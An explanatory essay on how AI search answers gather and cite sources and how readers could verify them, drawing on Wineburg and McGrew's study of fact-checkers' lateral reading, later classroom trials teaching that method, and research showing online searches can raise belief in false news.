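# Designing AI answers that users can verify the way professional fact-checkers do

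## What it takes to verify an AI answer

An AI answer is a written reply by a chatbot or search engine that combines material from several sources. ChatGPT writes such answers when it searches the web, and Google shows them as AI Overviews above its ordinary search results. They often link to web pages. In August 2026, 77% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 2026).

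Verifying an answer means using evidence from outside it to find out whether its claims deserve acceptance. Professional fact-checkers verify web pages through lateral reading, which means leaving a page to learn from other sites who is behind it and whether its claims hold. An AI answer is harder to check in one respect, since a single paragraph may rest on half a dozen pages. But software that has already fetched those pages could make checking easier by also displaying what a fact-checker would look for. What the software would need to display depends partly on how the links got into the answer.

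### How an answer gets its sources

*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes at length from a document in which Google describes how it produces these answers. The system starts from the ranked results for the user's query, checks that they are relevant, and passes snippets from them to a language model. The model may also run related searches, a technique called query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The model then writes a response from the results, and cites and links to pages that support it. Finally, the system chooses which of these links to show, and whether to show them as small icons in the text, grouped cards or a scrollable row, based on relevance, quality and layout.

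Similarly, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, looks at the results, and may then send narrower queries, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The answer therefore draws on pages found through queries the user did not write.

An AI answer comes with web sources only if the system searches. Google's developer documentation says that the model first determines whether a search could improve the answer. A companion page adds that the model may not use the search tool even when it is supplied, and that a response written without a search comes with no source data. The text then comes from training, the earlier stage in which the model learned patterns from a very large body of writing, and there is no page to point to. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*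 that an answer may also mix the two. This is awkward for readers because a sentence drawn from a fetched page looks exactly like one drawn from training.

AI systems also differ in when they add citations. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish systems that write citations together with the text from systems that draft the text first and add or check citations in a second pass. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, classify systems by whether the evidence arrives before, during or after the writing. They also point out that the standard method of fetching documents and having the model write from them (retrieval-augmented generation) does not by itself produce citations, so citation has to be built separately. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes another option, which is to trace a finished text back to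 its sources through signals inside the model, such as attention patterns, which roughly indicate which parts of the input influenced which words. Real products can combine these approaches. Google's *AI features and your website* describes models that continue to identify supporting pages while they generate the response.

Post-hoc citation means finding sources for a claim after writing it, as a student does when adding footnotes to an essay written from memory. For checking whether the claim holds, a page the system found afterwards can be as useful as one it used beforehand, provided the page contains the claim. But the link is not evidence of where the sentence came from. Searching for pages that support a finished sentence is also different from searching for pages that contradict it.

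### Four questions

A reader who wanted to verify one claim properly would have to settle four questions.

1. Does the source exist? A model can produce a plausible title for an article that nobody wrote.
2. Does the source contain the claim? This is citation support: whether the cited page states what the sentence citing it says. To settle it, the reader has to find the source passage, the exact words in the source on which the claim rests.
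3. Is the source trustworthy on this matter? A hospital may be an excellent authority on burns and a poor one on its own waiting times.
4. Do independent sources agree? Corroboration is agreement on a claim between sources that did not take it from one another. Google's document uses the same word for something weaker, namely linking to pages that support the response.

Any of these can go wrong while the rest are in order. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether coffee grounds keep slugs off lettuce, and gets this invented reply:

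> Yes. A ring of used coffee grounds keeps many slugs away. In a 2025 trial, ringed beds lost half as many seedlings as bare ones. (Link: "Slug barriers compared", *Garden Trials Review*)

Perhaps the article does not exist. *Garden Trials Review* is a respected journal with no commercial ties, but it never published an article with this title, which the model made up. The claim is still sound, because two agricultural colleges tested coffee grounds separately and both found that losses fell by half. But a reader who clicks the link lands on an error page and has no passage to check.

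Suppose instead that the article exists but compares coffee grounds with copper tape, and the tape produced the halving. The journal is still respectable and the two colleges still got their result with coffee grounds, so the claim survives, but a reader who opens the link and reads carefully will find that the page does not support it.

In another version, the article gives the same figure for coffee grounds as the answer, and the colleges agree. But the *Review* is published by a company that sells bagged coffee grounds, and nothing in the answer shows this. A reader who checks only the linked article is relying on a seller's claim alone.

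If horticulturists with no stake in coffee publish the journal, and the article does contain the figure, the claim can still be wrong. Suppose both colleges repeated the trial and found no difference between the beds, while a dozen gardening blogs carry the halving figure, which they all took from the *Review*. A reader who counts pages would find thirteen sources in agreement, although they all rely on one trial that two others failed to reproduce.

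In the last case, where other trials contradict the claim, the claim is probably false even if the citation is flawless. An answer designed only to link sentences to pages would not catch this, however careful the linking. The other problems (a missing article, a misread table or a publisher with a stake in the claim) undermine the citation, but the claim may still be true.

The questions also differ in how much time and effort a reader needs to answer them for one claim. Finding out whether a page exists usually takes a click, although a working link proves only that some page is there. Checking whether a citation supports the claim takes as long as finding the source passage, which can be many minutes in a long report. To judge whether the source is trustworthy, the reader has to leave the page and look up its publisher. Corroboration takes the most work, because the reader has to find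 other sources and then work out where each of them got the claim. Checking an answer with ten factual sentences can take up to ten times as much work as checking one.

OpenAI advises users to open a cited source to check that it supports the answer, to look at its date, and to use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. It gives no advice about the more laborious step of checking whether independent sources agree. A page can pass the easier checks, because it exists and contains the claim word for word, and still be weak evidence. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports a growing concern among experts and journalists that answer engines rely on AI-generated pages, which may well pass those checks.

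### What a page of search results leaves in view

People had to ask the same questions of ordinary search results, but those results kept their sources separate. A traditional search engine returns about ten ranked pages, each with a snippet copied from the page. Generative search, as Kirsten and colleagues describe it, turns source material into new text and can draw on tens of sources for a single response.

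For the slug question, a results page might list a shop promising total protection, a horticultural society whose trial found no effect, and a gardener who swears by the method. The reader can see that they disagree, and can hardly decide between them without some idea of who they are. An AI answer built from the same three pages might read: "Coffee grounds can help deter slugs, though results vary." The sentence is defensible, but the AI compared the sources before the reader saw anything, and it reduced the society's trial to "results vary". The reader cannot tell that one of the two parties reporting success was selling something.

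*Answer Bubbles* (2026) describes this as reconstruction, in which a system picks sources, changes their language and combines them selectively. A cautious chemist and an enthusiastic salesman end up sounding the same, so readers lose the differences in tone that might have put them on guard. Google acknowledged part of the problem in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), which warned that AI Mode, the company's conversational form of search, might in rare cases confidently present inaccurate information. It also warned that where the vast majority of the web takes one view of a topic, the response may reflect that imbalance.

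A chatbot can also hide gaps in what the web covers. Popular Science observes that a classic results page shows at once when the web has little or nothing on a question, whereas a chatbot is more likely to put together an answer anyway, perhaps from its training data, and present it confidently. Asking again is a weak check, because language models involve an element of chance and the same query can produce a different text the second time.

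This doesn't make a search results page better than an AI answer. Ranking is also a form of selection, and the reader still has to compare the ten snippets. A system that reads thirty pages may well compare them better than a hurried person would compare three. But the reader sees less of the evidence. As *Synthetic Sources* puts it, attention moves from visiting several links to a single response, and a reader who wants to redo the comparison has to reconstruct it from whatever the answer displays.

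### Trust and well-placed reliance

Researchers who study citations in AI answers often give trust as their goal. Schreieder and colleagues describe a field that aims to "increase trust" by making generated text traceable to evidence, and Saxena and colleagues write that AI systems must provide attribution to build trust in their outputs. Both groups also want readers to be able to verify the text, which is a separate goal. A citation format can help with one of these goals and hurt the other.

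Trust is an attitude, a reader's readiness to accept an answer without checking it, and it can be high or low whatever the quality of the answer. Reliance is the behavior of accepting the answer or acting on it. Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong. The opposite mistake is rejecting an answer that is right, which a reader who distrusts everything does constantly. Reliance is well placed when the reader accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.

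This example uses made-up numbers to show why more trust is not the aim. It compares three formats for displaying 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Format | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| More persuasive | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Easier to check | 72 | 4 | 88 |

With plain text, the reader accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and so cannot tell them apart. The persuasive format raises both shares to 90%. The reader still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts four more wrong answers, yet makes twelve more correct decisions in total. A reader who believed everything would make 80 correct decisions, more than with either format. A good format should get readers to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and only the last format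 does this.

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the reader accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. The share of correct decisions is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). If a format makes readers more likely to accept any answer, so that *a* and *b* both rise by *d*, the share of correct decisions changes by *d*(2*p* − 1), which is a gain whenever more than half the answers are right. Correct decisions can therefore increase even if readers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a good format has to widen the gap between *a* and *b*.

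Counting correct decisions also treats rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad, which is seldom true. Accepting a wrong dose of a medicine can do far more harm than rejecting good advice about slugs and losing a few lettuces. And if an experiment uses mostly right answers, any format that makes participants more believing will seem to help, unless the researchers report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

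## How fact-checkers, historians and students judged the same websites

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they judged the same web pages. Sam Wineburg is a professor of education at Stanford, and Sarah McGrew was a doctoral student there. McGrew and Wineburg (2019) later published a shorter version in a journal as *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*.

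### Forty-five people thinking aloud

Most earlier research had looked at typical internet users, who tended to do badly. Wineburg and McGrew wanted people who might do well. The fact-checkers worked for well-regarded news and political fact-checking organizations. The historians all had doctorates, taught at four-year colleges, and had been trained to ask who wrote a document and why. The students were in their first year at a university that rejected 95% of its applicants in 2016. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017), Wineburg called the participants "the opposite of a random sample" and said he had expected all three groups to be proficient.

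Each person spent about 45 minutes on six tasks, using a laptop and the live web. Wineburg and McGrew report three of the tasks in detail and describe the other results as broadly consistent. Participants said what they were thinking while software recorded the screen. At the start of every task, the researchers reminded them that they could follow links, open new tabs or search elsewhere, so those who stayed on a page chose to.

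Participants had up to five minutes for each website or search, with a warning one minute before the end. That is much longer than people usually spend on a page, judging by a Microsoft study Wineburg and McGrew cite, in which users spent no more than 70 seconds on 80% of the pages they visited. Each task had its own scoring rubric. To test the rubrics, two raters scored about a quarter of the material, and they agreed 92% of the time.

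### Two groups of pediatricians

The first task used articles about bullying from two organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organization of pediatricians. At the time it had 64,000 members and a paid staff of 450, and it publishes *Pediatrics*, the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians split from the Academy in 2002 because the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. The College had an estimated 200 to 500 members, one full-time employee and no journal.

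The College was a splinter group, but its website had an official-looking logo, the motto "Best for Children" and articles by doctors. The article on bullying had an abstract and a list of references. Its author advised schools not to build programs around any particular group of victims, and implied that programs to protect gay students amounted to "special treatment". Yet a study cited at a White House conference on bullying had found that over 80% of LGBT students had suffered verbal harassment. Readers who did not know the College's views could easily take the advice for neutral medical guidance instead of recognizing it as part of a campaign.

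Participants had up to five minutes per site to decide how far they would trust it as a source on bullying. A specific and correct description of a site earned two points, a vague or undecided description earned one, and a wrong conclusion, such as treating the two organizations as equally trustworthy, earned none. On the College's site, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the 25 students 0.16. On the Academy's site, the averages were 2, 1.2 and 0.4, respectively.

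When the researchers asked which site was more reliable, every fact-checker chose the Academy. Five historians gave no clear answer. Fifteen of the 25 students chose the College, and even the five students who preferred the Academy had learned little about how the two organizations differed.

Fact-checkers left the College's article after 32 seconds on average. Historians who left took 88 seconds and students who left took 100, but those averages omit the two historians and nine students who never left. Leaving the article was not enough by itself, since at least five of the seven historians who never investigated the College must have clicked through to another page without trying to find out whose site they were on.

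One fact-checker, whom Wineburg and McGrew call Checker C, reached his verdict in under two minutes. He spent eight seconds on the page before he typed the College's name into Google. He opened the Wikipedia entry, where he read that the College was a socially conservative association founded in protest against the Academy's position on adoption. He came back to the article after a minute and 20 seconds, and what he had learned about the publisher changed how he understood it. He paused at a phrase in the abstract, "no group should be singled out". He remarked that this is often code for students of color or gay students, and that he would never have known that from the article alone.

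Two historians worked in much the same way. One followed a link on the College's resource list to Focus on the Family, an evangelical organization, and began to suspect an agenda. The other searched for the College's name and found a headline on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, about the College's response to a same-sex marriage ruling. These sympathetic sources revealed as much about what the College stood for as a neutral one would have.

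The students mostly judged the sites by appearance. One liked the bullet points, section headings and lack of banner ads, and chose the College largely for its layout. Another took the ".org" in the web address as a hint that a government agency might have subsidized the site. Only one of the 25 students investigated the College much as the fact-checkers did, and only after spending nearly four minutes reading the article.

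### The references at the foot of the article

Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the College's article. "I can trust this site," one concluded after looking at the footnotes. Another reasoned, "they're citing real journals so I trust them a little bit more". Two wrongly said the list consisted entirely of professional or academic journals. Six of the ten references were to refereed journals, but one was to the Free Dictionary, two were to Yahoo News blogs and one was to the Alliance Defense Fund, a legal advocacy group.

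So these historians had not read the list very carefully, though a careful reading would not have helped much, because six of the entries were genuine journal articles. A reader would have had to open them to find out whether they supported the advice to schools, and none of the seven historians mentions doing so in the remarks that Wineburg and McGrew quote. Some students made the same inference. "There're references," one said. "Seems like a legitimate article."

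Trusting a source because it has references works well in the places where historians usually read, so their mistake here wasn't simply carelessness. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* quotes Wineburg's later book on the overlapping safeguards that keep citations in check in scholarly publishing, none of which apply to an unfamiliar website. A reviewer who knows the field may notice that a cited article does not contain what the author attributes to it, and an author who invents a reference risks their career. But anyone can type a list of journal articles on a website, and a book review from the American Historical Association points out that the College's references could have been entirely false.

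A reference list can be good evidence of reliability in one place and nearly worthless in another, depending on how many unreliable articles also have one. Suppose that 90% of reliable medical articles have a reference list, but only 30% of unreliable ones do. Seeing a list then triples the odds that an article is reliable. If adding references becomes easier for unreliable publishers, and 90% of their articles have them too, seeing a list doesn't change the odds. The list may look the same in both cases, and the reader can't tell from the page how easily an unreliable publisher could have produced it.

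A publication can also misrepresent a genuine source. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, complained that another of the College's publications had "pulled language out of context from a book I wrote". A reader who checked only that the book existed and that Collins was a leading geneticist would have found nothing wrong.

Wineburg thinks able readers are especially vulnerable to misleading sites because they trust themselves to judge a page by looking at it. They land on a professional-looking site with scholarly references, he told Education Week (2021), and conclude, "Looks OK." His study had no less able group for comparison, so it can't show that able readers do worse than others, but it does show that a doctorate in a discipline built on judging sources gives little protection.

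These findings matter for any text whose authority rests on visible citations, and an AI answer with a link after every sentence is a clear example. The links show that the system searched the web, but the software adds them routinely, to wrong sentences as well as right ones, and no reviewer checks them before the reader sees them. If readers treat the links as these historians treated the footnotes, links will make answers more persuasive without helping anyone check them. The historians' behavior makes it hard to assume that only naive readers would do this. Experiments on AI citations, discussed later, can test directly whether readers do.

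### Who runs minimumwage.com

The second task used an article called "Denmark's Dollar Forty-One Menu" on the website minimumwage.com. Its author argued that if the United States raised wages as Denmark had, food would cost more and the country would have fewer jobs, and linked to the *New York Times* and the *Columbia Journalism Review*. According to its About page, the site was a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit that sponsored nonpartisan research by independent economists.

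Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm, created both the website and the institute. The firm lobbied for the restaurant and hotel industries, which employ many low-paid workers and have an interest in the minimum wage. Neither site disclosed the connection, so even an intelligent reader could not have discovered it by studying every page of both.

Participants had five minutes. The researchers then told anyone who had not reached the institute's website that another person or organization paid for minimumwage.com, and gave them three more minutes to find out who. Participants scored 0 if they judged the site by its surface and never found the institute, 1 if they found the institute but learned nothing about it, and 2 if they described it as a nonpartisan research group. They scored 3 if they recognized it as an advocacy organization or raised serious doubts about it, and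 4 if they identified the public relations firm. Oddly, the scale gave more credit to someone who believed the institute's account of itself than to someone who had only found its name.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before the hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Average time to find the institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who identified the firm or its owner | 100% | 60% | 40% |
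| Average time to do so, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

On average, the historians took longer to find the institute, which the About page named, than the fact-checkers took to find the firm, which neither site named. The shares for historians and students also overstate how well they did on their own, because they include people who had the hint. Six historians and four-fifths of the students needed it, so at least half of the ten students who found the firm must have had help.

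Wineburg and McGrew describe, almost second by second, how one fact-checker, Checker A, evaluated an article. She looked at the article for six seconds and went to the About page, where she found the institute's name. She opened the institute's website in a new tab and, after three seconds on the home page, went to its "About Us" page. She scanned the description of a nonprofit research organization and said, "This is profoundly not helpful." Just over half a minute after starting, she opened another tab and searched Google for the institute.

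She read the snippets, skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations. The entry described the institute as one of several front groups created by a PR firm, and quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence of an office. After a minute and 27 seconds, she clicked on the reference for that quotation, which led to a National Public Radio story. She used the browser's search function to find the institute's name and check what SourceWatch had claimed, without reading the whole story. A little over two minutes into the task, she concluded that the institute was not a legitimate organization because its supposed staff worked for the PR firm. She returned to minimumwage.com only after reaching that conclusion, and called it "a very legitimate looking website" that was also advancing an agenda.

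SourceWatch is hardly neutral. Its publisher, the Center for Media and Democracy, campaigns against corporate influence, and the SourceWatch article *MinimumWage.com* refers to the firm's "attack-dog" websites. Checker A used the wiki as a lead. Like the College's article, it had references at the bottom, but she opened the one that mattered and found a reporter who had visited the place. This took well under a minute because the link led to a page she could search for the relevant words.

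SourceWatch and the radio story did not strictly corroborate each other, because both were quoting the same reporter. The Baffler's *Minimum Wage Debate Focusing Less on Poverty, More on Lobbying* also quotes him. He is Eric Lipton, who found a sign for Berman and Company at the entrance and reported that the institute had no employees of its own. A reader who counted these as separate confirmations would be counting one visit several times. Checker A traced the claim back to someone in a position to know, and one reporter who went and looked is good evidence of whether an institute has an office.

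News reports may not supply this background. In June 2026, The Washington Times (2026) cited the institute's figures on 26 coming minimum wage increases and described it only as "conservative". An AI answer that cited the newspaper could be accurate and name a well-known source, yet leave the reader knowing as little about the institute as most of the students did.

Some historians tried to do what Checker A did but failed because they lacked the technique. Historian K opened a new tab to look up minimumwage.com, but typed "minimum wage.com", with a space and no other keywords. Google returned a page of results from the organization she was investigating. She added "conservative?" and got another useless page. She then gave up, went back to the site and clicked on its "Research" tab to assess the research herself. This was more familiar work, but it could not tell her who was paying for the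 research.

Four-fifths of the students did not investigate who was behind the site in their first five minutes. One played with an interactive map of minimum wages by state for two minutes. Wineburg and McGrew call this aimless clicking "fluttering". The pages the reader visits all belong to the same publisher, though visiting so many can look like thorough research.

### Who paid for a lawsuit

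The fact-checkers were the slowest in the third task. Participants first read a short printed news report about *Vergara v. California*, in which nine public school students sued the state over its teacher tenure rules. The researchers then told participants that the legal bill had exceeded a million dollars and gave them five minutes to find out who had paid it. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who founded the organization Students Matter. The news report had not mentioned him.

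Students took an average of 1 minute and 42 seconds to find Welch's name, historians 2 minutes and 1 second, and fact-checkers 2 minutes and 8 seconds. Fact-checkers scored 3.6 out of 4, historians 2.4 and students 2.3. Someone who never found Welch scored 0. Naming him using one questionable source earned 1 point, and using two or more such sources earned 2. Using a source with well-established credentials, such as the *Los Angeles Times*, earned 3, and adding a second source to it earned 4.

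Student 17 took 34 seconds. He searched for the name of the case, looked briefly at the Students Matter website, returned to the results and found Welch's name on vergaratrial.com. The California Federation of Teachers, a union on the other side of the dispute, had set up that site, but he did not comment on this. Checker D took 50 seconds. She made her query more specific, then read the results page for nearly 20 seconds before clicking. She skipped three results connected with Students Matter, as well as the union's site and an organization she did not recognize, and opened Wikipedia and articles from three news organizations in separate tabs. She found Welch's name in Wikipedia's section on the litigants, then searched for it in a *Washington Post* article and found it there too.

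The student's answer was also correct. If the researchers had scored only the name, the two would have tied, and the student was 16 seconds faster. But the rubric measured how well each participant had grounded the answer, and it gave points for press reports and second sources, which fact-checkers routinely look for. This makes the gap in scores less impressive than the gap on the pediatricians' sites, where participants reached plainly different conclusions. Good grounding still matters over many searches, because Student 17's method would have given him a wrong answer just as quickly if the union's site had been wrong.

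Historian N went wrong by following a scholarly habit. He opened Wikipedia, went straight to its references for a link to the case, and spent nearly three minutes on the court document, which did not mention Welch. He concluded that the plaintiffs had a legal team "with deep legal pockets". Going to the primary source is the right instinct in archival research, but here it was a slow way to look for information that a court document would not be expected to contain.

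### What the moves consist of and what they require

Wineburg and McGrew named three habits that set the fact-checkers apart. One of them, taking bearings, is a term from navigation that they used to mean finding out what kind of source a site is before reading it closely. Checker C did this when he looked up the College before reading its article. On the pediatricians' sites, the fact-checkers took bearings every time, the historians about a quarter of the time and the students hardly ever.

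Lateral reading is the usual way to take bearings on the web. It is named for the row of browser tabs in which the fact-checkers opened other pages beside the original. They visited an average of six sites on the minimum wage task. Vertical reading, the opposite, means staying on a page and judging it by its content and appearance, reading up and down as on a printed page. Historian K's move to the "Research" tab was vertical reading, although it took her to a new page.

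The third habit, click restraint, means scanning the search results before choosing which to open. Checker D, for example, spent 20 seconds on the results page. Fact-checkers often read the whole first page of results, and sometimes the second and third, using the web addresses and snippets to work out who was behind each page. Wineburg told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute's news site, that they did not "confuse reliability with page rank". They knew that website owners use keywords and other techniques to push their pages up the list.

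These methods require background knowledge. The fact-checkers knew many publishers by name and roughly where they stood politically. They also knew that nonprofit status is a legal category and doesn't guarantee neutrality, so the institute's "About Us" page did not impress Checker A. One fact-checker, quoted by MiddleWeb from Wineburg's book, called Wikipedia "obviously flawed" but still used it as a quick test for bias. Others skipped the Wikipedia entry and went to its references.

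Search technique also mattered. This included putting a name in quotation marks so that Google looks for the exact phrase, adding a word like "funding", opening links in new tabs without leaving the results page, and searching within a long document. These are small things, but a misplaced space ended Historian K's investigation. Technique was not enough by itself. Most of the students handled tabs fluently and easily distinguished the *New York Times* from a supermarket tabloid, but they seldom thought to ask who was behind the page in front of them.

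Software could do some of this work, since it can search for a publisher's name in quotation marks every time and open as many tabs as needed. It is harder to automate the decision that SourceWatch was worth opening but not worth trusting on its own, or the decision that one has seen enough.

### How far the results carry

The groups were small. If two historians in a random sample of ten work like fact-checkers, the true share among all historians could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and this sample was not random. When Poynter raised this concern, Wineburg dismissed it, arguing that the sample suited the relatively small number of professional fact-checkers and historians in the country, and that researchers study experts to extract principles others might learn. The second argument is better, because watching ten experts can reveal a method that nobody had described. But the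 precision of an average depends mainly on the size of the sample, not the size of the profession, so the exact scores and times deserve little weight. The evidence that students struggle is stronger. In *Educating for Misunderstanding*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues surveyed 263 university students and found that a large majority could not identify satirical websites or cloaked ones, which hide who runs them.

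It is also uncertain how much of the fact-checkers' success came from lateral reading itself. They were younger than the historians, with an average age of 34 against 47, and they vetted online material all day. Two historians with the same training as their colleagues worked like fact-checkers, leaving the pages early, and were not misled by the College. This suggests that the method matters and not just the profession, but two people are too few to settle it. An experiment that taught lateral reading to some readers and not to others would be better evidence.

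The researchers also chose the sites, including two whose appearance was misleading, so people who judged by appearance were bound to do badly on those two. The study therefore can't show how often vertical reading fails on the web at large, where many pages that look professional really are. It also shows little about the opposite mistake, rejecting a sound source, because only the Academy's site offered a clear chance to make it. The fact-checkers didn't make that mistake, but a reader who distrusted everything would have done well on the other two sites.

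Participants knew that someone was watching and that they were supposed to judge trustworthiness. Wineburg and McGrew concede that this can distort people's usual behavior. I suspect it made everyone more careful than usual, in which case the historians and students would check even less at home.

The most important limit on applying these results to AI answers is the kind of question used in the tasks. Two were about the organization behind a website and the third was about who funded a lawsuit, so looking up names and money was always the right approach. Nobody had to decide whether higher wages cost jobs, and Checker A earned full marks without having an opinion on Denmark. Economists disagree on this question, and a lobbying firm's claim about it could still be true. A reader with an AI answer about wages usually wants to know about wages. Finding out who runs the website gives that reader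 a reason to look for better evidence, which they then have to find and compare.

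## Whether ordinary readers can learn to check like fact-checkers

Asking readers to look up an answer's sources helps only those who know how, and few people do without instruction. In a test described in *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI* (Breakstone, 2025), 3,446 US high school students judged a social media post offered as evidence of voter fraud in the 2016 Democratic primaries, and three of them identified the post's Russian source. The fact-checking site Snopes had debunked the videos behind the story in October 2016.

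People can learn lateral reading. Joel Breakstone counts 14 studies of teaching it, with about 10,000 participants in six countries. He works at the Digital Inquiry Group, which succeeded Wineburg's research group at Stanford and publishes lessons in the method under the name Civic Online Reasoning. McGrew reviewed the research in 2024 and found evidence of improvement at every age from elementary school to adulthood, according to a summary on the University of Maryland's *Sarah McGrew* page. The individual trials show how much teaching it takes and how far short of the fact-checkers the learners remain.

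### What six lessons can do

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of first-year students in a civics course at a public university with open admissions. For 136 of them, the course included six class sessions of lateral reading lessons and three homework assignments. The other 94 took the ordinary course with the same four instructors. The lateral reading lessons covered how to find trusted coverage of a claim, trace a photograph or article to its original, and look up a publisher, for instance by adding "Wikipedia" to a search.

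Before and after the lessons, the students judged four pieces of online content, some sound and some not, and explained their verdicts. A student earned the full four points on a piece only by looking beyond the piece itself and reaching a correct verdict. Before the lessons, 7% of all the students earned full points at least once. Afterwards, 61% of those who had taken the lessons did, but on average they earned full points on only about one piece in four. Students who had not taken the lessons earned full points on almost none.

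Students who took the six lessons scored 2.22 on average and the comparison group scored 1.15, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations. That is very large for six lessons, but partly because nearly everyone in the comparison group scored 1, so the scores varied little. Students took the test only two or three weeks after the last lesson, and their scores depended on writing down what they had done.

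Students who had taken the lessons earned full points 44% of the time on news stories, but only 14% of the time on problems about who was behind a message, such as a video on coal technology from the National Mining Association. The second type was most like the tasks the fact-checkers had found easy, and its scoring was generous, since three of the five possible trust ratings counted as correct. A likely reason for the gap is that someone has often already published a verdict on a viral story, while readers of a trade association's video have to work out for themselves what the association's interests imply.

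Another 39% of these students never earned full points, though they knew as much about the media in general as their more successful classmates. Asking students about their habits would not have revealed the problem either. Before the lessons, they reported using such checks between "sometimes" and "often", but hardly any did so on the test.

The largest classroom trial in the United States was a bit less encouraging. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons on about 500 students in government classes across an urban Midwestern school district (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*). Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that students who took the lessons doubled their scores but still earned only half the possible points. The effect was 0.34 standard deviations, which would put the average student who took the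 lessons ahead of about 63% of those who didn't. The people who wrote the curriculum ran the trial, and Google's charitable arm paid for it.

One of the lessons covers the mistake of rejecting a sound source, which Wineburg and McGrew's original expert study could barely measure. Students first look at the Against Malaria Foundation's plain ".com" website, which asks for donations in red, and find by searching that the charity is well respected. They then look at a post by Joseph Mercola, a physician with over 280,000 followers, and discover that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned him about illegal claims for his products. Judging by appearance would have led them to reject the charity and trust Mercola.

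Cutting the teaching down to a single video seems to lose most of the benefit. Martini, Floris and colleagues tested this in *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, with 2,288 Italian students who judged Instagram posts on their phones. A 21-minute video on lateral reading and click restraint did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, though it helped indirectly, through the small share of students who used the techniques. Another video, about the tricks of misinformation, made students more skeptical of everything, including sound science.

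Some of the difficulty may come from teaching two skills under one name. For *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), McGrew and Elizabeth Reynolds listened to students discuss their searches during lateral reading lessons. They concluded that judging a source and verifying a claim involve different reasoning and should be taught separately. A student judging the mining association has to ask what it knows and what it wants, but verifying its claims about coal takes other evidence, whose sources the student also has to judge. The study examined how students reason, not how much they improve, so it doesn't show that separate lessons would work better. But the distinction helps explain why searching can go badly wrong.

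### When searching made people believe false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, mostly within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers counted their most common verdict as correct. Two of the experiments compared people who were told to search online with people who weren't. In the other three, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table shows the change in the share of articles that people rated as true, in percentage points.

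| Experiment | True articles | False or misleading articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search before judging | +7.2 | +5.7 |
| 2. Judge, search, judge again | +2.1 (not significant) | +7.1 |
| 3. As in 2, three to six months after publication | +4.7 | +6.6 |
| 4. As in 2, COVID-19 articles only | +3.0 (not significant) | +6.7 |
| 5. Search on Google before judging | +15 | +10.7 |

Searching made people more inclined to believe the articles they had read, both true and false. In the experiments where people searched before judging, belief in true articles rose at least as much as belief in false ones, so searching did not clearly make them worse at telling the two apart. The results of the other three experiments look worse. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed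 it changed theirs to "false". The effect was about as large months later, so waiting for fact-checks to appear didn't solve the problem.

Aslett and colleagues suspect that people fell into data voids, topics on which a search engine has little credible material to return. Unreliable sites often copy stories from one another, so someone who looks up a false story may find several pages that seem to confirm it. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google results, which included at least one unreliable news site for 38% of those searching about false articles and 15% of those searching about true ones. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because people's choice of search terms helped determine their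 results.

One of the false articles warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered". Reliable publications had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led back to the people who had coined it.

Pasting in a whole headline or web address had a similar effect: 77% of such queries about false articles returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. But only about 9% of queries did this. At those rates, they would account for roughly a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable site, so telling people not to paste headlines would not prevent most of those results.

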